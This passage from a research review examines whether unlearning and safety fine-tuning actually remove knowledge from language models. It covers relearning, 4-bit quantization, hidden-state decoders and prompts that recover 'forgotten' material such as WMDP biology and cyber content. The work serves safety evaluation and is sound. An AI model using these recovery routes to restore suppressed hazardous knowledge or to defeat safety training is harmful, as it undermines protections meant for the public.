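Another approach measures how much a model has to learn from its training examples before it can do a task. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes eliciting an ability the model already has from teaching it a new one. Both can improve accuracy by the same amount, but eliciting should take fewer bits of information from the examples.

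They explain their measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, encoding each with the model's current predictions, so an answer that the model expects takes few bits and a surprising one takes many. After each answer, both train their copies on it in exactly the same way. The excess description length is

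EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L(θ*)

The sum is the total number of bits Alice sends, where ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode answer yᵢ to question xᵢ using the weights from just before the model trains on that example. The second part is the number of bits needed to encode n new answers using the fully trained model, which has weights θ* and needs an average of L bits per answer on unseen questions. The difference is the information the model has absorbed from the examples and can use on new questions.

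Suppose there are 1,000 questions with four options each, so sending an answer takes 2 bits when the model is guessing. One model guesses on the first 20 questions, then learns what the task requires and needs only 0.2 bits per answer. Alice sends 20 × 2 + 980 × 0.2 = 236 bits. Sending 1,000 new answers with the trained model would take 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 bits, so the EDL is 36 bits. A second model improves steadily from 2 bits per answer to 0.2 over the whole list. Alice sends about 1,100 bits, so the EDL is about 900 bits.

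If the questions concern independent facts, the first model must have already stored the answers. Suppose training on 1,000 answers reduces its loss on questions about 100,000 other facts from 2 bits each to 0.2, an improvement of 180,000 bits. The training answers contained at most 2,000 bits in total, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from information already in the weights, provided the questions don't reveal the answers. For a model that never learned the facts, Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected EDL is zero if the answers are random, because training on some of them doesn't help with the rest. Random Birthdays is close to such a case.

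A low EDL is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge when that knowledge is a skill, because a few examples can teach a simple enough rule to a model that never knew it. Donoway and colleagues therefore look at how EDL per example changes as the dataset grows. It falls steadily when training elicits an ability the model already has, but it may rise at first when training teaches a new one, since the model has to see many parts of the task before any of them are much use.

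These patterns were reported in arithmetic and reasoning tasks on models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one experiment, a model was first taught multiplication in a different notation, so the ability was known to be there. The information needed to learn the target task then fell by a factor of about 10 to 100.

Donoway and colleagues also trained small adapters to find the point at which these began to do worse than training the whole model. That point was roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for eliciting and above 1 bit for teaching. The teaching threshold is of the same order as the storage capacities other researchers have measured, which makes sense if the adapter has to store something new. Donoway and colleagues say the reasons for these thresholds are still an open question.

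The measure could help show whether an unlearned model is remembering a subject or learning it again, but the paper's experiments don't include unlearned models. The result also depends on the training method. Learning a new answer format can cause misleading changes early on, so the paper recommends counting only the tokens that contain the answer.

### Information in the hidden states

A model computes its answer in a series of layers, and the answer may be present at an intermediate layer even if the model never gives it. *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this possibility. (Wei, Niu and colleagues' study of supporting facts has the same main title.) Each layer passes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, to the next, and the last step, the decoder, turns the final hidden state into a score for each possible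 next token.

Let S be the sensitive answer, R the hidden state, C the text so far and Z the token that the model produces. Suppose the answer shifts the hidden state along some direction by an amount μ, and random variation along the same direction has variance τ². Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about this variation,

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

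N(μ) measures how widely the shift varies across answers, and equals its variance if the shift follows a bell curve. ε measures how much the decoder responds to changes in the direction of the shift. If N(μ) is 15 times τ², the hidden state carries at least ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits about the answer, enough to choose among four options. If ε is zero, the output contains none of this information. Unlearning can therefore stop a model from outputting the answer by making its decoder insensitive to the shift, without changing the hidden state.

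A model could satisfy the theorem's first line without having stored the fact in its weights, because that line includes what the text itself reveals about the answer. The question determines which answer is correct, so a hidden state that merely copied the question would carry information about the answer in this sense. The second line measures only what the output adds for someone who already has the text.

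Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new decoder for each layer of several unlearned models, using 80% of the forget set, and tested whether it could produce the answers to the other 20%. One question, based on a news article, was when Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party. Three models, each unlearned with a different method, answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but in all three, a decoder on an intermediate layer gave the correct year, 2005.

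The decoders also recovered substantial information on TOFU and on WMDP biology, often where the models' own answers revealed almost nothing. RMU scored lower than two rival methods on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, which suggests better unlearning, but decoders that could write free-form answers recovered more from the RMU model than from the other two.

The decoders were tested on questions they hadn't trained on, so the argument and its main weakness are the same as in the split test. The TOFU forget set has 400 questions about only 20 authors, so questions about the same author could easily fall on both sides of the split. Feng and colleagues found that even questions about different authors can be related. Training the same decoders on a model that had never seen the material would show how much they can learn from the training questions alone.

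A decoder's failure to find knowledge is poor evidence that the knowledge was removed. Li and colleagues tried simpler probes on RMU models, and these found little even though they only had to choose among the four options. Deeb and Roger point out that attackers could still extract the information from RMU models with carefully written prompts. A probe measures only the signals that a particular input produces, and the weights can contain a fact that doesn't affect those signals until another prompt or further training brings it out.

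## How much knowledge returns after unlearning, and what predicts the amount?

Published results on relearning range from almost complete recovery to almost none, partly because "unlearning" covers methods that change different parts of a model, and by very different amounts.

### How the methods work

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. Most unlearning methods try to raise the loss on the forget set without raising it on the retain set. They do this by minimizing a sum:

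L = L_forget + λ L_retain

The first term falls as the model gets worse at the forget set. The second rises as the model gets worse at the retain set or, in some versions, as its predictions on that set move away from the original model's. The coefficient λ weights the second term.

Gradient ascent is the simplest choice for the first term. Each update makes the forget text less likely, and the method has no built-in stopping point. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried it without a retain term in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, the models scored zero on the material they should have kept.

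Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes smaller updates as the text to be forgotten becomes less likely. It multiplies the gradient ascent update by 2σ(βr), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is a constant. Here r is the logarithm of the ratio between the text's probability under the current model and its probability under the original model. At the start, r is 0 and the factor is 1. If β is 1, the factor drops to about 0.02 when the text is 100 times less likely, so the updates nearly stop.

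*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) presents a method with an explicit rule for stopping when most tokens of the forget text no longer dominate the model's other likely choices. If at least a share 1 − α of a passage's T tokens each have a probability of at most ρ, the model recites the whole passage with a probability of at most ρ^((1 − α)T). For a 50-token passage in which 45 tokens each have a probability of at most one half, this bound is about 1 in 35 trillion. The bound covers only word-for-word recitation and, as Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't limit how well the model answers a reworded question.

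RMU trains on a model's internal activations instead of its outputs. It minimizes ‖h − c·u‖², where h is the activation at a chosen layer while the model reads text about the subject to be forgotten, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets the length of the target. The later layers then receive something close to noise whenever that subject comes up.

Mentioning the unlearned subject can lower a model's accuracy even when the subject is irrelevant to the question. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built an unlearning benchmark called BLUR, took general-knowledge questions from MMLU and replaced one wrong option with a term from the forget set. The right answers stayed the same, but the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU fell from 61% to 50%. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO scored about the same as before the change.

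### How much came back

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) cites seven earlier studies in which unlearned models recovered knowledge after modest further training, including Che and colleagues' 2025 work on model tampering. The amount recovered varies with the unlearning method, how strongly the researchers applied it and what the further training contained.

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) classify forgetting by whether it also ruins performance on the retain set and whether relearning reverses it. In one experiment, they applied gradient ascent to a six-billion-parameter model for 100 successive unlearning requests, using scientific abstracts and computer code as the forget sets. The table shows accuracy in percent and a measure of how far the model's internal signals had drifted from the original.

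| Strength of unlearning | Forget set | Retain set | Drift after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9 | 65.5 | 0 |
| Mild | 16.8, then 80.8 after relearning | 14.4, then 65.2 | 9.6 |
| Moderate | 9.1, then 80.0 | 6.2, then 65.0 | 11.5 |
| Aggressive | 0.0, then 2.1 | 0.0, then 1.8 | 133 |

Accuracy fell sharply in all three models after unlearning, but two of them recovered completely. Xu and colleagues explain that small changes to the weights, especially in the last layers, can disrupt a model's output probabilities while leaving most of its internal signals intact. The third model permanently lost the targeted knowledge, along with everything else.

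The models in this experiment relearned from the forget set itself, so the return of the forgotten material doesn't prove that the weights still held it. The relearned models scored slightly higher on the forget set than the original model, so the training evidently taught them something. The recovery on the retain set is better evidence, because the relearning data did not include that material, but it may reflect a general command of language and code more than particular facts. Xu and colleagues also report that in their main experiments, a small fraction of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

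They found one case of what they call "seemingly irreversible" forgetting without a general collapse. The method updates only the parameters with the most influence on the forget set. In one run, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and rose only to 31.5% after relearning. Accuracy on the retain set, which measures ability the model was supposed to keep, fell from 65.5% to 51.4%. The relearning data contained nothing from the forget set, so this test was milder than the one in the table.

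### Relearning without the answers

BLUR avoids reteaching by using relearning text that doesn't contain the answers to the test questions. Hu and colleagues applied several unlearning methods to three subjects: Harry Potter, the hazardous topics in WMDP and a group of famous people. They then trained each unlearned model on text that was closely related, less related or unrelated to the subject. They scored the longest sequence of words that the new answer shared with the original model's answer, as a fraction of the original answer's length. These are the scores for NPO:

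| Subject | After unlearning | Closely related text | Less related text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| WMDP topics | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

In Hu and colleagues' figures, all three methods they tested scored lower on famous people after training on unrelated text. This contradicts their statement that relearning raised the score for every subject and method.

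It is hard to tell how much knowledge these scores represent, because a wrong answer can share many words with the right one. Unlearning the WMDP topics also left some models producing garbled text, even in reply to harmless questions, so further training may have restored their fluency as well as their knowledge.

The benchmark also pairs a harmless question with one about the forgotten subject. For the Harry Potter model unlearned with gradient ascent, the overlap with the original answer to the harmless question fell from 0.31 to 0.14. The main comparison doesn't include this score for the original model, so some of the drop may come from asking two questions at once.

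Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, dispute the conclusion that related text brings back more knowledge. The three kinds of text in BLUR differed in length, so the models trained on them received different numbers of updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. When they gave every model the same number of updates and recorded its best score, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared.

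Sentence form may matter more than topic in predicting how much knowledge returns. Similarity of form can be measured by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1, which gives a score between 0 and 1. In experiments on the TOFU benchmark, which is about invented authors, text with a similar form but a different topic restored more of the forgotten answers than text on the same topic with a different form. The answers were the full names of invented people, which a model could hardly guess, so their return is good evidence that the names were still in the weights.

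Their analysis of the updates suggests this happens because training on similarly phrased text changes the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten text would. This fits Sondej and Yang's account, in which unlearning mostly damages mechanisms that many facts share. Yoon, Hong and colleagues paraphrase the forget set in many ways before unlearning, and they report that this reduces later recovery and does less damage to the model's other abilities.

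### How often the model saw a fact

Models tend to store facts more fully when those facts appear more often in training, so frequent facts might also be harder to unlearn. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested this on four versions of GPT-2 with 20 million to 210 million parameters. They trained the models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used, with one group of people appearing ten times as often as the rest. By the end of training, the models answered questions about frequent and infrequent people almost equally well.

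Krishnan and colleagues then unlearned one attribute at a time, using only questions and answers. In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20% for both groups. But when they had the model continue a biography from its opening, it retained about 20 percentage points more accuracy for the frequent people than for the infrequent ones, a difference that the question test alone would not have shown.

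Another version of the experiment trained the models to reply "I don't know" when asked about the facts. Their accuracy at completing biographies containing those facts never fell below 98% for either group, so frequency made no difference. The training had suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge.

Krishnan and colleagues tested unlearning on real facts using OLMo-7B, an open model whose pretraining data is public. They took questions about capital cities, book authors and assorted facts from Wikipedia, and counted how often the two names in each fact appeared close together in the data. The median frequent fact had at least 100 times as many appearances as the median infrequent one. When they unlearned capitals, the model forgot the infrequent ones faster and more completely, both when giving the answer and when judging a statement true or false.

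A famous capital appears more often than an obscure one, but it also has more connections to other facts, which could help preserve it. The experiment with invented people avoids this problem because their attributes were assigned at random. However, neither experiment trained the models further after unlearning. They show that another kind of question can still recover more of a frequent fact than of a rare one, so relearning would probably recover more of it too.

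This is mildly encouraging for removing dangerous knowledge, because specialized details that appear in few documents should be easier to unlearn than textbook material that appears in thousands. The textbook material would also be a greater loss, since much of it has legitimate uses.

### The size of the weight change

Zhang and colleagues found that quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits, can undo unlearning by itself. They used gradient ascent or NPO to unlearn news articles or the Harry Potter novels from models that had trained on them. With a retain term, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantization and 83% after quantization to 4 bits.

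The rounding rule is

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N − 1)

Here w is a weight, N is the number of bits, and Δ is the distance between neighboring permitted values. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the largest weight is 200, so Δ is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33. At 4 bits, both values round to 25 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so the change survives almost intact. In the experiments, rounding to 8 bits also brought back very little of the unlearned knowledge.

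Unlearning lowered one Harry Potter model's score for reproducing the novels' text from 99.8 to 13.0, and rounding to 4 bits then raised it to 75.6. This was about 89% of the original model's score after rounding, which was 85.3. A comparison model, fine-tuned without the novels, scored 13.6 after the same rounding. The rounded models were closer together on questions about the novels, where the unlearned model scored 34.6, the original 36.8 and the comparison model 24.1.

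This is unusually clear evidence of suppression, because simple rounding uses no data. In relearning, one always has to ask whether the training text supplied the answers. Here the rounded weights depend only on the unlearned ones. In the notation of the previous section, where Y is the answer and U(θ) the unlearned weights,

I(Q(U(θ)); Y) ≤ I(U(θ); Y)

Rounding can destroy information about the answer but can't add any, so everything that came back was already in the unlearned model.

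*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured how much unlearning changes a model's weights. Gradient ascent with a retain term left about 83% of the weights in a seven-billion-parameter model unchanged. The average change was 0.00003, while the permitted values at 4 bits were 0.27 apart. A change of that size has roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of moving a weight across a rounding boundary, because the weight must already lie right beside one. After rounding to 4 bits, more than 99.9% of the weights had the same value as in the rounded original.

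In these models, then, the coarse values of the weights still hold the forgotten content, and unlearning makes small adjustments that change how the model uses that content without erasing it. This doesn't show which layers hold the content, and it might apply less to a model filled to its capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding such models to 4 bits removed about two-thirds of what they stored, so rounding would have less to bring back.

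Zhang and colleagues tried an obvious response, making larger changes. Their method raises the learning rate but updates only the parts of the model that matter most for the forget set. When they combined it with gradient ascent, the score for reproducing the Harry Potter text was 16.6 before rounding and 16.4 after, whereas with the usual method it had jumped to 75.6. But the score on the material to be kept was 35.5 after rounding, compared with 51.3 for the usual method. In another combination, accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell from 35% to almost zero. They add that the method is very sensitive to its settings.

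Mishra and Mehreen instead penalize the model if its outputs on the forget set stay too close to the original model's. They report better resistance to rounding, but their results on news articles don't support this. After rounding to 4 bits, the usual method scored 24.4 for reproducing the articles, ten versions with the penalty scored between 24.2 and 37.0, and the original model scored 36.2.

Relearning can undo unlearning even when rounding a model's weights does not. Xu and colleagues found that neither rounding nor cleverly written prompts could restore models that had collapsed under repeated unlearning, but relearning restored many of them completely.

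### Distance and direction

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that how far unlearning shifts a model's internal signals might also predict relearning. To calculate this drift, they find the two directions in which the original model's signals vary most at each layer, measure how far the signals have moved in the plane of those directions, and average over the layers. The two models that later recovered had drifted by about 10, and the one that did not had drifted by 133. Accuracy right after unlearning was a much weaker sign of which models would recover.

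But the model with the large drift no longer worked, and any model can be made to forget by breaking it. Chen and colleagues compared only unlearned models that still worked. They used 30, made with five methods, three sizes of forget set and two sizes of model. For each one, they calculated the total distance that unlearning had moved the weights, then measured how much of the TOFU material came back after relearning.

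The rank correlation between distance and recovery was −0.36, where −1 would mean that recovery always fell as distance rose. Without the models made using Chen and colleagues' own method, the correlation was −0.10, which is close to no relationship. Distance seems to separate ruined models from working ones, but it does little to predict which working models will resist recovery.

Their alternative asks which weights moved. For each weight W, let x_f be the typical strength of the signal that reaches it when the model reads forget text, and x_r the strength when the model reads retain text. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, they define

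F = |W| · x_f / x_r

R = |W| · x_r / x_f

alignment gap = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

F is large for weights that matter mainly to the forget set, and R is large for weights that matter mainly to the retain set. D is the squared change in each weight, and the cosine measures how well two patterns match regardless of their size. The gap is large if unlearning changed the weights that matter mainly to the forget set and few others.

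The correlation between this gap and recovery was −0.78, or −0.74 without the paper's own method. A plausible explanation is that training changes a weight in proportion to the signal that reaches it. If harmless text sends almost no signal through a weight, training on that text will hardly change the weight, and whatever unlearning did there will remain. The argument weakens if the attacker also has forget-set text, which does send signals through those weights. The correlations are more impressive because they come from that harder case.

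The 30 models are not independent, since all of them learned about the same fictional authors. The gap also separates broad types of method better than it ranks similar methods. Methods that adjust nearly every weight a little, such as gradient ascent and RMU, all have gaps close to zero.

Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a method that sets selected weights to zero. After applying each unlearning method to a model with one billion parameters, they retrained the model on a mixture of forget-set and retain-set text and scored how much of the forgotten answers they could extract. The score was 0.74 for RMU, 0.40 for gradient ascent, 0.33 for NPO and 0.10 for their method. A model that had never trained on the forget set scored 0.07 after the same training.

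This resistance came with a loss of general usefulness. Before relearning, the model scored 0.38 on general usefulness, compared with 0.60 for the model that never saw the forget set. A gentler version scored 0.49, but its extraction score after relearning was twice as high.

The method did less well on real knowledge. With a model of 14 billion parameters, it lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58% to 43%, and accuracy was still 42% after training on retain-set text. With RMU, accuracy fell to 48% but returned to 55% after that training. The new method's forgetting lasted, but the model still scored well above chance. The new method also lowered the model's MMLU score from 79% to 67%, while RMU lowered it by less than 1 point.

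### Main and minor patterns

Other researchers look at directions in a model's internal signals instead of individual weights. Xiao and colleagues' method, which did well on the split test, comes from this work. They sort the directions by how much the signals vary along them. The few directions with the most variation carry patterns that many texts share, and ordinary unlearning makes most of its changes there. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change in these directions but much less of the change in the others.

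Their simplified theory gives the share of a change that relearning reverses as approximately

1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where σ² is the variance of the signals along a direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose relearning has reversed 95% of the change in a main direction, which makes cσ²T equal to 3. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is 0.03 and relearning has reversed only 3%.

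Xiao and colleagues checked that the main directions were responsible by building versions of their method that steered unlearning away from other directions. After retraining, the version that avoided the main directions scored 31.6% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, compared with 36.9% for a version that avoided the same number of middling directions and 37.6% for one that avoided the same number of random directions. The biology scores had the same order, but the differences were smaller.

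Avoiding the main directions helps little by itself. Adding this step to plain RMU reduced the cybersecurity score after retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9%. Most of the improvement in the best results came from Sondej and Yang's filter, which also protects general ability. RMU alone lowered the MMLU score from 65.1% to 52.8%, while RMU with the filter lowered it only to 64.1%. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether their unlearning survives rounding, which matters because resistance to relearning and resistance to rounding seem to depend on different properties of the change unlearning makes.

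*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (Chang and Khanna, 2026) reaches a related conclusion from theory. It studies methods that start from a trained model at a low point of the loss, then lower the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set. Training on the retain set pulls the weights back toward the starting point, while training on the forget set pushes them away.

Suppose the retain set's pull has a weight of 0.6 and the forget set's push a weight of 0.4. If both sets are equally sensitive to a direction in the model's weights, the net effect there is a pull of 0.2, and the model returns to where it started. If only the forget set is sensitive to a direction, nothing opposes the push and the model moves away. Chang and Khanna call the degree of overlap in sensitivity "coherence" and derive conditions, accounting for the random noise of training, under which the model stays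 where it started or moves away.

They also prove, for a small two-layer network, that stronger memorization makes forgetting easier. "Memorization" here means fitting the peculiarities of single examples instead of features that many examples share, so the result need not contradict the finding that frequent facts are harder to unlearn. Peculiarities overlap less than shared features, so the model can lose one without disturbing the others. In this theory, unlearning succeeds when the model leaves the loss minimum it reached in training, but the new weights may still contain traces of the example.

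All of this work suggests that the main obstacle is overlap between unwanted and harmless knowledge. Forgetting lasts best when the unwanted knowledge depends on weights or directions that harmless knowledge hardly uses. That may be nearly true of an obscure date, but it probably isn't true of expertise in virology, which draws on the same biology as medicine. Li and colleagues' RMU model did lose harmless knowledge of virology along with the dangerous kind.

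### Model size

A larger model has more capacity, so it might retain more of what a developer tries to remove. Di Gennaro and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on TOFU's invented authors, then unlearned some of them. In the fine-tuning stage, scores grew as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.27 for repeating an answer exactly and 0.11 for answering a reworded question. So a tenfold increase in size raised the first score by about 86% and the second by about 29%.

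After unlearning, this difference largely disappeared. With both methods tested, models of all sizes scored similarly on the forget set, but the larger models kept more of their other abilities. On this evidence, larger models are better candidates for unlearning.

But these scores were measured right after unlearning, with no relearning afterward, and a low score at that point can mean the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. Krishnan and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments suggest that this might be the case. As the models grew from 20 million to 210 million parameters, unlearning became better at stopping them from answering questions about people, but the larger models kept more of their ability to complete the same people's biographies. The two findings are compatible if unlearning suppresses more knowledge in larger models but removes less of it.

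Chen and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to models with one billion and three billion parameters, then trained the models on a mixture of forget-set and retain-set text. The larger model recovered more of the forgotten material with every method except NPO. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger model may have learned the material better before unlearning.

### Bits per parameter

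To predict how much knowledge returns, these studies use the frequency of a fact, the size of the weight change, the drift of internal signals, the overlap with harmless knowledge and the number of parameters. None uses the number of bits a model stores per parameter. The number of parameters is the closest to capacity, but it indicates only how much a model can store, not how much it has stored.

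If each invented person in the GPT-2 experiments takes about 60 bits, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, the 10,000 biographies contain roughly 600,000 bits. That is 0.03 bits per parameter in the smallest model and 0.003 in the largest, while such models can store about 2 bits per parameter. All four models therefore used only a small fraction of their capacity, and the largest, which used the smallest fraction, kept the most knowledge after unlearning.

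An average for the whole model also can't explain the differences that these researchers found within one model. Unlearning affected the frequent and infrequent people differently, even though they were in the same network, with the same number of bits per parameter. The average can't explain differences between methods either. Xiao and colleagues started every method from the same model, but after retraining, the biology score was 26% with one method and 59% with another.

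Bits per parameter might still help explain why more knowledge returns in one model than in another after the same unlearning. To test this, researchers would need to fill models to different fractions of their capacity, include the same set of facts in each, and then apply the same unlearning and relearning to each model. Invented biographies would suit this test well because researchers can count the bits in them before training.

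## Does safety fine-tuning change what a model knows?

Safety fine-tuning, a more usual safeguard than unlearning, teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In its simplest form, developers collect requests x with the responses y that they want, then train the model to minimize

L(θ) = −E[log₂ p(y | x)]

where θ is the model's weights, p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to request x, and E is the average over the examples. Suppose the right response to a dangerous request is a refusal. If the model gives that refusal a probability of 1%, the loss is about 6.6 bits. Raising the probability to 99% reduces the loss to about 0.01 bits, and training then has almost nothing left to correct.

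The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so the harmful answer becomes less likely as a reply to that request. But a model that still holds the facts behind the answer can have just as low a loss as one that has lost them, because the formula doesn't include those facts or the other contexts in which the model might use them. Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes highly rated responses more likely. This method also scores only the responses.

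Erasure could still happen as a side effect, because fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the facts.

### How few bits fine-tuning needs

One way to judge how much fine-tuning changes a model is to ask how many bits it takes to describe the change. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, restricted the change to

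θ = θ₀ + P(z)

where θ₀ is the original weights, z is a short list of numbers, and P is a fixed random rule that spreads those numbers over all the weights. Training could adjust only z. They looked for the shortest list that reached 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning.

RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, needed 207 numbers to learn to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. At 32 bits each, that is about 6,600 bits, or less than a kilobyte. A similar task with pairs of questions took 774 numbers. Larger models generally needed fewer numbers.

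At 2 bits per parameter, RoBERTa-Large could hold about 710 million bits, over 100,000 times the size of the fine-tuning change, and today's larger models could hold billions. So this restricted kind of fine-tuning can add very little to what pretraining stored.

It can't remove much either. Anyone who had the fine-tuned weights and the 6,600 bits could subtract the change and get the original weights back, apart from rounding errors. If Y stands for all the facts in the training data and b for the number of bits that describe the change, then

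I(θ₀; Y) − I(θ; Y) ≤ b

The fine-tuned weights therefore lack at most about 6,600 bits of the information that the original weights held about those facts.

This limit holds only because the change is a fixed amount added to the weights. A short rule that takes the weights as input can destroy far more. For example, rounding every weight to 4 bits takes one line to describe but can erase much of what a model at capacity has stored. The limit also doesn't apply to ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights freely. Aghajanyan and colleagues showed that a small change would be enough for simple language tasks, but those tasks did not include refusing requests.

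Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues extended this approach to current models and harder tasks in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). They define a task's complexity, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with the model's help. The program can include a prompt, compressed training examples or a small adapter. (Excess description length instead measures what a model absorbs from its training examples.) Nobody can calculate the shortest possible length, so each program they found gives only an upper bound on the task's complexity.

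Before adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. Raising it to 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits. The smallest model, SmolLM3 3B, kept improving until the program reached about 50 billion bits, which is roughly the size of all its weights and so no shorter than a whole new model.

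After the developers' own fine-tuning, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. One explanation is that fine-tuning makes what the models learned in pretraining easier to use. But the developers had included training data for the same test, so fine-tuning may also have taught the models something new.

A few thousand bits can thus bring out much, but not always all, of what a model can do. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to assess how much a published model helps with unsafe tasks, though they did not test any such tasks.

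### A thin layer over intact abilities?

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) examines whether fine-tuned models keep abilities that no longer appear in their output. Jain and colleagues trained small transformers to count certain letters in a string, then fine-tuned them to count a different letter. Even after a model stopped giving the old count, a simple probe could often read it from the intermediate layers. They concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" to an ability and leaves the ability largely intact. Larger weight updates sometimes changed the ability more, particularly when it was of little use for the new task.

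They also trained models to write simple stories and fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. They then trained these models on twists again, along with a control model that had seen none in pretraining. At the start, a classifier found twists in 12% of the stories from the control and from two of the fine-tuned models. Early in the new training, this rose to 56% and 44% for the two fine-tuned models and 31% for the control. Later it was 69% and 81%, compared with 44% for the control. By the end, the control had caught up.

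The training examples contained plot twists, so the return of twists proves little by itself. Their faster return is better evidence that the fine-tuned models had kept something useful. But writing plot twists is a storytelling skill, and the experiment doesn't show whether models also keep particular facts after fine-tuning.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, studied factual knowledge directly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B before and after fine-tuning. Each model judged pairs of statements, one true and one false, such as claims about which country a city is in. The researchers then copied the model's internal signals from the true statement into its processing of the false one, one layer and word position at a time. If the model then judged the false statement to be true, that layer and position carried relevant knowledge.

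Repeating this throughout the model produced a map of where the knowledge appears during processing. In the Llama models, the maps before and after fine-tuning correlated at about 0.98 or higher. Signals copied from the original model nearly always worked in the fine-tuned one. Copying in the other direction often failed, so fine-tuning had evidently added new ways of representing the facts. The internal signals associated with refusing changed much more than those associated with the facts.

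This supports the idea that fine-tuning leaves facts in place, at least common facts of this kind. But the maps show where knowledge has an effect, not how many facts remain. Du and colleagues also set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing the maps, which hides small differences.

Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning does have a cost. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared answers to the same questions before and after training, because an average score can hide losses. A model that forgets one president and learns another has the same score as before. They counted the questions that went from right to wrong and subtracted the share expected from lucky guesses:

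F_chance = (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

Here a and b are accuracy before and after training, and k is the number of options. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, about 6.7% of the original answers were lucky guesses. The model would now miss 30% of those, so 2% of all the questions would go from right to wrong by chance.

Training models to follow instructions caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models forgot less. Harmon and colleagues warn that a newly wrong answer may mean that the question no longer brings out knowledge the model still has.

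In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), Ye, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama models on factual questions about places. Models trained on 1,920 examples scored up to 14 percentage points lower than models trained on 240. Training on facts that the original model barely knew lowered scores the most.

Ye and colleagues could undo up to 90% of the weight changes from fine-tuning without lowering accuracy, so most of the changes were unnecessary. Undoing them sometimes raised accuracy by more than 10 points. Because the restored values came from the original model, this doesn't show that the fine-tuned weights still held the lost facts. The fine-tuning in these experiments also taught facts rather than refusals, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety fine-tuning.

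### The compression argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the effects of safety fine-tuning are fragile because pretraining uses far more text. The paper treats a model as a compressor of its training data. A model with limited capacity can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most bits overall by favoring the larger pretraining dataset.

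Let D₁ be the pretraining data and D₂ the much smaller fine-tuning data. Suppose that someone adds a small amount of different data, and let l be its size as a fraction of D₂. Under certain assumptions, Ji and colleagues prove that

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with k = |D₁|/|D₂|

where γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses each dataset, and Θ means "up to a constant factor." If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger, the model's fit to the fine-tuning data worsens on the order of 10,000 times faster. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

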